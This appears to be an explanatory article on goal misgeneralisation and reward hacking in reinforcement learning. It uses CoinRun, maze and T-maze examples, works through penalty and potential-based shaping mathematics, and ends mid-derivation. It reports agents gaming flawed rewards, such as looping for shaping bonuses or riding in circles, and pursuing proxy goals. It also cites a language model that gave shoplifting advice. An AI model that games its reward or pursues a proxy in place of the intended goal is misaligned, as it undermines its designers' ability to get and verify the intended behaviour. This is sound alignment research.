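# Reward penalties against proxy goals and their effect on generalisation in reinforcement learning

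## What is a proxy goal, and what is a penalty meant to do about it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from rewards. At each step, the agent receives a full or partial observation of the environment's state and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a single number as the reward. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes a maze in which the observation is a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. The agent can move in one of four directions or stay still, and it earns a reward of 10 when it reaches a piece of cheese.

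An agent's policy is the rule by which it picks its actions. In the experiments below, a neural network computes the policy by taking in an image and outputting a probability for each action. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode (one attempt at the task), with later rewards counting for less. If r₀, r₁, r₂, … are the rewards at successive steps, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) used γ = 0.999, so shorter routes to a reward give slightly higher returns. A reward of 10 counts for about 9.5 if it arrives after 50 steps and about 6.1 if it arrives after 500.

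Each episode takes place on a level, such as one particular maze. The training distribution is the range of levels that training draws from and how often each kind appears. Situations of a kind that training did not cover are out-of-distribution. Two policies that behave the same way on every training level earn the same return there, even if they would behave differently elsewhere.

The true goal is what the designer wants the agent to achieve. A proxy goal is a different goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour in training but different behaviour in some new situations. For example, if the cheese is always in the upper right corner during training, the agent takes the same paths whether its goal is to go to the cheese or to go to the corner. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) makes the idea exact by treating both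 goals as reward functions. A level distinguishes the goals if some policy that is best under the proxy reward is not also best under the true reward. If there is no such policy, training on that level can never count against a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly. A distinguishing episode is one in which the two goals call for different behaviour.

Here, "goal" describes an agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) attribute a goal to an agent when its behaviour amounts to doing some task well. Under their definition, the agent does not have to represent the goal internally or want to reach it.

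Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a proxy goal. An agent that gets stuck against a wall has a capability failure instead. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two by comparing how well an agent's path is explained by efficient pursuit of some goal and by a fixed rule with no goal. If the first explanation makes the path more probable and the agent still earns little reward, they count the case as goal misgeneralisation. In a small grid world, where they could compute both probabilities, paths that led reliably to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for paths from a policy that no longer navigated competently. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

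*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with two learned models, one of how the world changes and one of what earns reward. A better model of the world would normally help the agent cope with new situations, but if its model of reward is biased, the same improvement makes it more competent at reaching the wrong goal.

### The coin at the end of the level

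*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to test how well agents handle levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles between them. A level ends when the character hits an obstacle, collects the coin or uses up 1,000 steps, and the agent receives a reward only for collecting the coin.

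Langosco and colleagues trained agents on the version of CoinRun in Procgen, a suite of games with procedurally generated levels. Collecting the coin gave a reward of 10, and the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, and trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. They then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents still avoided enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. This happened across training runs with different random seeds.

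An agent that simply runs right will hit many coins by accident, so scores on this test need careful interpretation. Langosco and colleagues estimated the number of accidental hits by making the coin invisible, and found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often when it was visible. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different algorithm, a network with memory, and ten random seeds, and their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not it could see the coin. Both results suggest that any remaining tendency to seek the coin is small, but they differ on whether there is one.

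In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) report that their ordinarily trained agent collected 59.13% of randomly placed coins over 50,000 levels, while a crude policy that cycled between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right collected 55.50%. They suspect that the small difference comes from skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and they show the trained agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Their scoring differs from that of Langosco and colleagues, and the paper promotes a proprietary method of the company Aligned AI, so the figures do not transfer directly. They still show that an agent can collect more than half of the coins without looking for them.

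Langosco and colleagues also varied how often the coin was out of place in training. Placing it randomly in just 2% of training levels sharply reduced goal misgeneralisation, and more randomisation reduced it further. A reader of an earlier account of the work, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), estimated from the plot that misgeneralisation fell to about a third at 2%, and noticed that outright failures, in which the agent dies or gets stuck, became more frequent as the coin was randomised more often. The drop at 2% is striking because a policy that ignored the coin but otherwise played perfectly would still have collected it on at least 98% of the training levels.

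### The cheese in the corner

The maze experiment has the same structure in two dimensions. In Procgen's original maze game, the cheese lies at a random spot. Langosco and colleagues fixed it in the upper right corner for training and put it back at random spots for the test. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the upper right corner. This is the fixed-location proxy, the goal of going to where the target stood in training.

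They then weakened the link between the cheese and the corner over a series of training runs. The cheese could be anywhere in a square region in the upper right, and the side of that region grew from 1 to 16 squares across the runs. As the region grew, the agent did better on mazes with fully random cheese, but it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because the corner is no longer a perfect guide once the region is larger than one square.

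Mini and colleagues found that the networks whose training region measured 1×1 or 2×2 squares did not pursue cheese outside the upper right 5×5 squares. For the network with a 5×5 training region, they ran 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside that region and the routes to the cheese and the corner forked. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these. Three distances predicted whether it would do so with 82.4% accuracy: the distance from the cheese to the corner, the distance from the cheese to the fork along the passages, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the fork. The agent tended to reach cheese that was near the fork or near the corner. It therefore seems more accurate to say that this network has two goals whose strength depends on the maze than that it has one wrong goal. Mini and colleagues also found eleven channels inside the network whose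 activity tracked the cheese's position.

The maze and CoinRun results are somewhat hard to reconcile. In the replication by Shah and colleagues, spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to produce an agent that went for coins anywhere, but a 5×5 region in the maze produced only the mixed behaviour just described. The algorithms and networks differed as well as the games, so nobody has isolated the cause. One plausible factor is that a CoinRun agent often can't go back for a coin it has run past, while a maze agent that heads for the corner ends up close to the cheese and needs only a short detour.

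Why should an agent learn the proxy at all, when the true goal would earn just as much? Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to win when they are easier to learn, either because they rest on simpler features or because they offer more frequent feedback than the true goal. "Move right" is about as simple as a policy can be. Their third game, Keys and Chests, illustrates frequency. The agent earns reward only for opening chests, each of which uses up a key, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. (In a further maze the agent had to choose between an object's colour and its shape, a matter of cues rather than places.)

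### The policy and the value estimate can learn different proxies

PPO trains a policy together with a value estimate, which is a prediction of the return still to come from the current state. The algorithm uses this estimate to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. Langosco and colleagues examined what the policy and the value estimate had each learned in CoinRun.

They first compared value estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Next they made the end wall permeable. The value estimate peaked when the agent was touching the wall, so a policy that followed the estimate would have stopped there or turned back. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.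 The value estimate had come to depend on the wall and the policy had learned to move right, although the reward had only ever been for the coin.

The policy and the value estimate can disagree because, as jbkjr and Langosco explain, the agent does not use the value estimate when it chooses an action. They also tested a CoinRun agent that other researchers had trained and published. Its value estimate had appeared to give the coin credit on ordinary levels, but the agent ignored displaced coins, just as theirs did. Jacob Hilton cautioned in a comment that this agent had learned on an older version of the game with slightly different graphics, so the test was further from its training than the experimenters had realised. A penalty changes the returns from which both the policy and the value estimate learn, but a lower value estimate for the corner does not show that the agent has stopped going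 there.

### A right reward with the wrong goal, and a wrong reward

In CoinRun and the maze, the reward was correct because the agent earned it only for reaching the target. Reward hacking begins with a flawed reward, which an agent can earn without doing the task. Suppose a designer, hoping to speed up learning, gives the maze agent one point each time it steps onto a square beside the cheese. In a 500-step episode, the agent can step on and off that square and collect about 250 points, compared with 10 for eating the cheese.

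Langosco and colleagues note that an agent exploiting a badly specified reward scores highly on that reward, while a misgeneralising agent scores poorly on its training reward in the new environment. Shah and colleagues write that the feedback is incorrect in specification gaming, their term for failures of the reward, but correct in goal misgeneralisation, where several goals fit it equally well. Both faults can occur in one system (*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, 2025), and they can be hard to tell apart. When the language model InstructGPT gave advice on shoplifting, Shah and colleagues could not determine whether it had applied a goal of being informative too broadly or whether human raters had rewarded such answers.

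A penalty does a different job in each case. Under the flawed reward, stepping on and off the square beside the cheese yields the most reward, and subtracting one point for each step off it would correct the reward by removing that gain. In the fixed-cheese maze, the reward needs no such correction, because going to the cheese already yields the most on every level. A penalty can still reduce the reward for following the proxy where it diverges from the intended goal, but only if training includes episodes where that happens.

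### Five forms of penalty

One example illustrates all of them. The upper right corner of a maze is 30 steps from the start. On one level, the cheese is in that corner. On another, it is down a side passage, 30 steps from the start and 40 from the corner. Eating the cheese gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, which otherwise ends after 500 steps. The penalty sizes are invented, and the example omits discounting.

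A conditional penalty applies only when the agent follows the proxy and misses the true goal. In the cheese example, the designer deducts 5 points if the episode ends with the agent in the corner and the cheese uneaten. An unconditional penalty applies whenever the agent does the proxy behaviour, so the agent loses 5 points for entering the corner even when that is the right thing to do. A detector penalty applies when a separate model or rule classifies the agent's behaviour as a shortcut. The detector might examine the agent's route and deduct 5 points if the agent seems to have headed for the corner regardless of where the cheese was. It can miss real shortcuts and can also penalise agents that didn't take one.

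Reward shaping adds extra terms to the task reward to guide learning. A designer could subtract 0.1 for each step that brings the agent closer to the corner and add 0.1 for each step that takes it further away. This makes the corner an anti-goal, a state that the shaped reward pushes the agent away from. Finally, a step penalty subtracts a small amount, such as 0.01, for every step until the cheese is gone. This penalty does not depend on the corner, and it discourages the proxy goal only because an agent that waits in an empty corner keeps losing reward.

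| Form of penalty | Cheese in the corner; agent goes there | Cheese in the side passage; agent goes to the corner and stays | Cheese in the side passage; agent goes to the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Conditional | 10 | −5 | 10 |
| Unconditional | 5 | −5 | 10 |
| Detector | 10, or 5 after a false alarm | −5, or 0 if it misses the shortcut | 10, or 5 after a false alarm |
| Shaping term | 7 | −3 | 11 |
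| Cost per step | 9.7 | −5 | 9.7 |

Every form of penalty widens the gap between the last two columns, except where the detector makes a mistake. The forms differ in how they treat correct behaviour in the first column. The conditional penalty does not penalise that behaviour, so it adds nothing to training in which the cheese is always in the corner. The unconditional penalty and the shaping term do affect such training, but they penalise the only route to the cheese.

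To penalise an agent for visiting the corner, the designer must first recognise the corner as the likely proxy. For a conditional penalty, the training program must also have access to the cheese's location. Both requirements are easy to meet in a simulated maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study an alternative, minimax-regret training, which searches for levels where the agent falls far short of the best possible return. This method requires no prior knowledge of the proxy, but it does need a reliable reward on the levels it finds.

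Two experiments by Shah and colleagues, neither of them designed as a test of penalties, show how a negative reward can be present throughout training and leave a proxy untouched. In one, an agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. A partner bot that knew the order was present for part of the training, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then substituted a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed that one too, piling up negative reward and doing far worse than a random policy, even though its past rewards were among its observations. In training, following the partner had led to the right spheres, so the penalty had given the agent no reason to stop. (Training also included a side task of predicting the partner's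 position, which may have strengthened the habit.)

The other experiment suggests that a penalty can help to create a proxy. On a small grid, an agent gained 1 point for each apple and lost 1 point whenever a monster caught it without a shield. Shields earned no points, but the penalty made them worth collecting while monsters were present. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept favouring shields over apples in longer test episodes, even when no monsters were left. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, with the same rewards and penalty, experienced monster-free stretches during training and switched to apples.

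## When does a penalty change which behaviour is best?

A smaller, T-shaped maze makes the comparison exact. The agent starts at the foot of the stem, walks up to the junction and turns into the left or right arm, which ends the episode. In training, the target is in the left arm in a fraction 1−e of episodes and in the right arm in the remaining fraction e. The agent can't see into the arms from the junction, but a sign beside the stem shows which one is correct. The sign is an informative cue, meaning an observation that indicates where or what the true goal is. The agent receives a reward R for finding the target, loses c for reading the sign, and receives a conditional penalty p for turning into the wrong arm.

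The calculations below use R = 1 and c = 0.05 and leave out discounting. A detour could cause a loss of that size. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, about 51 extra steps reduce the value of a reward of 1 to 0.95.

Three policies matter here: always going left (the fixed-location proxy), following the sign, and always going right. A policy that mixes them at random earns a weighted average of their returns, so it can't beat the best of the three.

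| Policy | Average return | e = 0.02, p = 0 | e = 0.02, p = 2 | e = 0.1, p = 0 | e = 0, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | (1−e)R − ep | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Read the sign and obey | R − c | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Always right | eR − (1−e)p | 0.02 | −1.94 | 0.10 | −2 |

Reading the sign beats always going left if R − c is greater than (1−e)R − ep. Cancelling R and rearranging gives

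e(R + p) > c.

The term R + p is the difference in reward between finding the target and missing it, and e is how often reading the sign makes that difference for an agent that would otherwise go left. Their product is the expected gain from reading the sign, and reading it reduces reward by c. With e = 0.02, R + p has to exceed 2.5, so the penalty has to exceed 1.5. With e = 0.1, the expected gain is 0.1 even without a penalty, which is twice c. With e = 0, an agent that always goes left never incurs the penalty, so the expected gain is zero however large p is, and no penalty of this kind can make the sign worth reading.

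The inequality may also help explain why CoinRun agents improved so much when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in only 2% of training levels. The coin was in plain view, so the agent gave up almost no reward to find it. When c is close to zero, even a very small e makes pursuing the true goal better. In the T-maze, 2% is not enough, because using the sign loses the agent more reward than it gains.

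### A penalty works like extra weight on rare episodes

In an episode with the target on the left, the sign-reader earns 0.05 less than the agent that always goes left. In an episode with the target on the right, it earns R + p − c more, which is 0.95 without a penalty and 2.45 with a penalty of 1.5. To get the same effect without a penalty, the designer could count each right-arm episode 2.45 / 0.95 ≈ 2.58 times. This is equivalent to raising the share of right-arm episodes from 2% to 5%, at which the two agents earn the same average reward without a penalty.

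The designer can change which behaviour has the highest average return by using either a larger penalty or more distinguishing episodes. Minimax-regret training uses more distinguishing episodes. A larger penalty makes learning harder. The required penalty is c/e − R, which rises from 49 at e = 0.001 to 499 at e = 0.0001. At e = 0.001, a random batch of 1,000 episodes has about a 37% chance of containing no right-arm episode, and in such a batch the penalty has no effect on an agent that goes left. When a right-arm episode occurs, that agent's return falls from 1 to −49. The standard deviation of its return is about 1.6, compared with about 0.2 if the designer instead puts the target on the right in 5% of episodes and applies no penalty. A learning algorithm estimates the average return from samples, so it will need many more of them with the large penalty.

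The calculation also assumes that the agent reads the sign without error. Suppose it misreads the sign in a share m of episodes. Its average return becomes (1−m)R − mp − c, and the condition for reading to be worthwhile becomes

(e − m)(R + p) > c.

With e = 0.02 and m = 0.01, the penalty has to exceed 4 instead of 1.5. If the agent misreads the sign as often as the target is on the right, no penalty is large enough, because an agent that reads the sign incurs it at least as often as one that ignores the sign. An agent that is only beginning to learn what the sign means will misread it this often for a while.

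### Charging for every visit to the left arm

Now suppose the designer replaces the conditional penalty with an unconditional penalty of q for every visit to the left arm. The agent that always goes left earns (1−e)R − q. The sign-reader goes left in a fraction 1−e of episodes and earns R − c − (1−e)q. The agent that always goes right earns eR and incurs no penalty. For e = 0.02 the returns are as follows.

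| Charge q | Always left | Read the sign and obey | Always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| 1 | −0.02 | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | −0.52 | −0.52 | 0.02 |
| 2 | −1.02 | −1.01 | 0.02 |

Reading the sign is not the best policy at any penalty q. The sign-reader overtakes "always left" only when q exceeds 1.5, the same threshold as before, but "always right" has already overtaken the sign-reader at q ≈ 0.95 and "always left" at q = 0.96. The proxy, "always left", is therefore best when q is below 0.96. Above that, the best policy makes the opposite mistake and avoids the left arm even though the target is there 98% of the time.

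The two penalties apply to different left turns. An agent that turns left without reading the sign incurs the conditional penalty with probability e, so each such turn reduces its reward by ep on average, or 0.03 when p = 1.5. The sign-reader turns left only when the target is there, so it never incurs this penalty. The unconditional penalty applies in 98% of the sign-reader's episodes and in all of the other agent's. Because this difference is only 2%, the designer needs an unconditional penalty of 1.5 to create an average gap of 0.03, and that penalty is larger than the reward for reaching the target.

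An unconditional charge can work when c, the reward lost by reading the cue, is small enough. The sign-reader is best if q lies between c/e − R and R − c/(1−e), and such values exist only if c is less than 2Re(1−e). For e = 0.02, c must be below about 0.039. At c = 0.03, any charge between 0.5 and 0.97 succeeds. At c = 0.05, an unconditional charge is both necessary and sufficient only when the target is on the right in roughly 2.6% to 5% of episodes. The designer would therefore need to know e and c fairly well to use this method.

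A penalty above 0.05 for turning without having read the sign makes skipping the sign worse than reading it, even at e = 0. But at e = 0 the sign always points left, so an agent that reads the sign and obeys it gets the same return as one that reads it and goes left regardless. The penalty therefore gives the agent a reason to read the sign, but not to use what it says.

### When the cue is free, the penalty only changes the scale

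Suppose next that reading the sign costs nothing and that every episode ends either in success or in one kind of failure. Let s be the share of episodes in which a policy succeeds. Its average return is

sR − (1−s)p = s(R + p) − p.

Suppose an episode returns R if the policy succeeds and −p if it fails, where p is the penalty. A policy that succeeds with probability s then has an expected return of s(R + p) − p, which rises with s however large p is. The penalty therefore leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, and the policy that succeeds most often is still best. The penalty only rescales and shifts the returns, multiplying each by (R + p)/R and then subtracting p. With R = 1 and p = 1.5, a return of 1 becomes 2.5 − 1.5 = 1 and a return of 0 becomes −1.5.

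Dividing every return by (R + p)/R restores the old units and removes the penalty, but it also reduces the deduction for reading the sign from c to cR/(R + p). With a penalty of 1.5, a deduction of 0.05 is equivalent to one of 0.02 without the penalty. A conditional penalty can change the best policy in the T-maze because the return depends on this deduction as well as on success or failure, and the penalty makes the deduction smaller relative to the difference between success and failure.

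A penalty leaves the best behaviour unchanged only under strict conditions. With discounting, all episodes must last equally long, since otherwise a late failure is penalised less than an early one. Success and failure must also be the only possible outcomes. If an agent can run out of time and receive 0, a penalty for wrong turns makes running out of time relatively more attractive, and an agent that stands still may score higher than one that tries to reach the goal.

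*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* and later work study which changes to rewards leave behaviour the same. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove that only three kinds of change preserve an agent's ranking of all gambles between possible courses of events. A designer can multiply all rewards by a positive number, add a potential-based term (explained below) that has the same value at every starting state, or alter rewards for transitions that can never occur. The penalty with a free cue combines the first two. A penalty for turning left and missing the target is an example of the third if the target is never on the right in training.

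A designer can change the reward in far more ways if only the optimal policies have to stay the same. Skalse and colleagues show that a new reward has the same optimal policies as the old one if and only if there is a function Ψ, assigning a number to each state, that satisfies the following condition. For every state s and action a, the expected new reward plus γ times the expected Ψ of the next state is at most Ψ(s), with equality exactly when a was optimal in s under the old reward. Ψ(s) is then the best return available from s under the new reward. A designer can therefore lower the reward for an already suboptimal action by any amount without changing which policies are optimal.

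The result implies that penalising the proxy does not change which behaviour is best in the mazes and platform levels where the agent can see the target. For example, the earlier conditional penalty deducts 5 points if the agent ends in the corner with the cheese uneaten. Ending the episode that way was never optimal, because the agent could have earned 10 points by eating the cheese. The deduction lowers the reward for this mistake but leaves the best policy unchanged on that level and every other. A penalty can change which behaviour is best only where the proxy was at least as good as the true goal before the penalty, as in the T-maze, where the agent has to give up some reward to find out about the target.

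### Nearly optimal policies

A penalty on a mistake could still matter because training does not find exactly optimal policies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model this by assuming that training produces some policy whose average return is within ε of the best, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They prove that if the share of distinguishing levels in training is at most ε, at least one policy within this tolerance pursues the proxy perfectly after training. This is because a policy that fails completely on some share of levels and plays perfectly on the rest falls short of the best average return by at most that share.

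In the T-maze with a free sign, suppose e = 0.02 and ε = 0.03. Always going left falls short of the optimum by 0.02, which is less than ε, so training might settle on it. A penalty of 1 raises the shortfall to e(R + p) = 0.04, and the policy is no longer good enough. But the penalty also doubles the range of returns, from [0, 1] to [−1, 1]. If the designer rescales returns to [0, 1], the shortfall is 0.02 again. Whether the penalty rules out the proxy therefore depends on whether training tolerates a fixed shortfall or one that grows with the size of the rewards. The theorem doesn't specify which, and the answer probably varies between algorithms.

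Policy-gradient methods such as PPO adjust the network in the direction that raises the average return fastest. If the penalty only rescales the return, it changes the length of each step but not its direction. A penalty of 1.5 makes each step 2.5 times as long. Raising the learning rate would have the same effect, and an algorithm that divides returns by their spread would remove the difference.

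### The bicycle that rode in circles

Reward shaping can unintentionally change which behaviour is best. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. On each lap, it collected reward for the half that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

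Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) illustrate the problem with a short line of states that has the goal at its right end. Each ordinary step gives a reward of −1, and the final step into the goal gives 100. From the far left, the direct route takes three ordinary steps, for a total of 97. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each ordinary step to the right. The direct route now totals 106, but a step to the right followed by a step back gives (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1, and the agent can repeat this forever. Without discounting, the agent can get more reward by going back and forth for long enough than by going to the goal, which is a case of reward hacking.

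A penalty for moving back removes the incentive to loop. If the designer adds 3 points for each step to the right and subtracts 3 for each step to the left, the agent loses 2 points per round trip, as it did before any shaping. The direct route still earns 106. The extra points now depend only on where the agent starts and ends.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a theorem. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to every state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the designer adds

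F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward. In Klassen's example, the potential rises by 3 from each ordinary state to the next. The theorem states that every policy that is optimal with the added term is also optimal without it, and the other way round. This holds for any choice of Φ, including a bad one.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that writes out the return of one episode. Let the episode pass through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, with rewards r₀, …, r_{N−1}. Without shaping, the return is U = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^{N−1}r_{N−1}. With shaping, each reward rᵢ becomes rᵢ + γΦ(sᵢ₊₁) − Φ(sᵢ), and the discount factor multiplies this by γⁱ. The extra terms are therefore

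[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γ^N Φ(s_N) − γ^{N−1}Φ(s_{N−1})].

Each bracket begins with a term that the next bracket subtracts. γΦ(s₁) cancels against −γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) cancels against −γ²Φ(s₂), and so on along the whole episode. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Only the two ends survive, and the shaped return is

U + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The agent cannot influence its starting state, so −Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. If the potential is zero in the state where the episode ends, the middle term is zero. If the episode never ends, the middle term shrinks towards zero as N grows, provided γ is less than 1 and Φ is bounded. In both cases, shaping subtracts the same amount from the average return of every policy that starts from s₀, so the best policies stay best, which proves the theorem. Shaping also leaves the differences between the policies' average returns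 unchanged, so, as Klassen notes, near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive number, can make a previously suboptimal policy optimal. Such a change can still be harmless in a particular environment, as the conditional penalty with a free cue is in the T-maze. Skalse and colleagues studied which changes are safe in a given environment, and their result on suboptimal actions covers many more such cases.

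### What is left over at the end of an episode

The surviving term γ^N Φ(s_N) can change which behaviour is best. Grześ gives an example in which the agent chooses between two final states. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10; the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. If the agent chooses from a state with potential zero, the shaped return is 100 + 10γ for the first and 1,000γ for the second. For any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, the agent does better by choosing the state with no reward. An earlier remedy was to leave out the shaping term on the last step, but Grześ points out that the same problem can then arise one step earlier. He instead sets the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends, even if it ends because time has run out. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in episodes that pass through it.

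The shaped reward in the earlier corner example depends on this leftover term. Without discounting, its penalty or bonus of 0.1 per step is potential-based shaping in which Φ is 0.1 times the distance to the corner. The start is 30 steps from the corner, and the cheese in the side passage is 40 steps from it. An agent that ends at the cheese receives 10 + 4 − 3 = 11, while one that ends in the corner receives 0 + 0 − 3 = −3. Shaping therefore widens the gap between them from 10 to 14, and the extra 4 comes from the potential of the final state. If the designer follows Grześ's rule and sets that potential to zero, the two agents receive 7 and −3, and the gap is 10 again.

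A shaping term that meets the theorem's conditions is safe, but it can't make the proxy any worse compared with the true goal. To make the corner an anti-goal in a way that changes this comparison, the designer has to break those conditions, and then nothing guarantees that the new best policy is the intended one. An unconditional penalty for entering the left arm of the T-maze breaks them, and it either does too little or makes the agent avoid the target.

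### Shaping changes what an agent learns first

Potential-based shaping never changes which behaviour is best, but it can help an agent find good behaviour sooner. Many algorithms learn Q-values, which estimate the return from taking a given action in a given state and then acting as well as possible. Shaping lowers the true Q-value of every action in state s by the same amount, the state's potential Φ(s), so the ranking of those actions doesn't change. Klassen points out that if the designer could set Φ(s) to the best return available from s, the best return in the shaped task would be zero in every state. An agent that started with estimates of zero would then have little to learn about the states' values.

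Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent receiving potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent that receives none but starts with the potential added to its Q-values. Under a broad class of methods for choosing actions, the two agents' behaviour is indistinguishable. Shaping of this kind therefore amounts to a set of initial guesses. Their quality affects how quickly the agent learns, but experience eventually corrects them. The equivalence is best taken as a guide for large neural networks, where changing the estimate for one state also shifts the estimates for similar states.

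In the T-maze, the designer could give the place beside the sign a potential of 0.5 and every other place a potential of zero. Without discounting, the agent gains 0.5 when it steps up to the sign and loses 0.5 when it walks away. Early in training, the agent has experienced the gain but has not yet learned to expect the loss, so it will tend to visit the sign more often. Later, its estimates include both, and the gain and loss cancel out. If visiting the sign reduces the reward by 0.05 and the target is on the right in 2% of episodes, always going left is still best, so an agent that keeps learning has a reason to stop visiting the sign.

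Reward changes that are not potential-based can also alter how learning proceeds. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy-gradient learning in a simplified model with one input and a fixed list of possible outputs. The paper is motivated by language-model training, but the mathematics applies to any choice from a fixed list. In the simplest version of the model, each output has a score that determines its probability. That score grows at a rate equal to the output's current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. The score of a fairly good, common output can therefore grow faster than that of a better but rare one.

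Suppose an agent chooses among the three T-maze policies as three outputs, where e = 0.02 and reading the sign doesn't reduce the return. It starts out choosing "always left" with probability 0.6, "always right" with probability 0.35 and "read the sign" with probability 0.05. Their returns are 0.98, 0.02 and 1, so the average is about 0.65. The score of "always left" initially grows about eleven times as fast as that of "read the sign", although reading the sign is better. If the designer cuts only the return of "always left", to 0.5, the ratio falls below three. Reading the sign is still the best policy, but the penalty makes the agent less likely to spend a long time on the second best.

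Shang and colleagues prove that such mediocre outputs can delay learning for an arbitrarily long time, and that setting their reward below its true value can speed up progress towards the best output. They also show that changing the reward of an output the agent is very unlikely to produce has almost no effect within a given training time. To help in this way, a penalty must therefore apply to something the agent already does often. Their model assumes exact gradients and a very simple policy. It shows that a penalty can help without changing the optimum, but gives little indication of how often this happens in a maze with thousands of steps and a deep network.

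### Why shaping can't break a tie

Now suppose that reading the sign doesn't reduce the reward and the target is always on the left. In training, an agent that always goes left and one that obeys the sign both get a return of 1 per episode. A potential-based term subtracts Φ(s₀) from both returns, so they stay equal. A conditional penalty subtracts nothing from either, because neither agent ever misses the target. An unconditional penalty for entering the left arm subtracts q from both. The two agents make the same turn at the junction in every training episode, so any reward based on that turn is the same for both.

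The network still learns one policy or the other, or something in between. Which one it learns can depend on its initial weights, which features are easier to learn and the order of its early experiences, and shaping can influence that order. A potential beside the sign might happen to produce an agent that looks at the sign. But once the agent reliably turns left, further training doesn't favour obeying the sign over ignoring it, and a small change of any kind could reverse the outcome.

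The tie also makes it harder to work out the agent's goal by watching it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to infer a reward function from behaviour and note that two different reward functions can have exactly the same optimal policy. Observing that policy in the same environment, for however long, does not reveal which reward function the agent is optimising. They cite earlier work in which combining observations from several environments reduced the ambiguity. In the T-maze, one episode with the target on the right is enough to distinguish an agent that follows the sign from one that always goes left.

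## Do penalties make agents explore more or less?

The calculations so far compared finished policies, but an agent in training has to find a better policy before it can adopt it. With PPO, the agent explores by sampling each action from the probabilities that its network outputs, so it sometimes tries actions it doesn't yet favour. A penalty makes the actions that led to it less probable, so the agent gets less experience of them. Whether it then explores more or less overall depends on what it does instead.

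After training, an agent's weights no longer change, so it explores an unfamiliar maze only if training produced a policy that explores. A method can increase exploration during training without producing an agent that explores afterwards.

### When standing still pays better than guessing

An agent in the T-maze can also stand still until time runs out, which earns 0. Early in training, it can't read the sign. If it picks an arm at random, it finds the target half the time, however often the target is on the right. With a reward of 1 for the target and a conditional penalty of p for the wrong arm, its average return is 0.5 − 0.5p, so guessing earns less than standing still once p exceeds 1. At p = 2, guessing earns −0.5 on average, although an agent that could read the sign would earn 0.95.

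Now let a be the share of episodes in which the agent picks the correct arm. Leaving out the 0.05 that it loses by reading the sign, turning beats standing still if a − (1−a)p > 0, or

a > p/(1+p).

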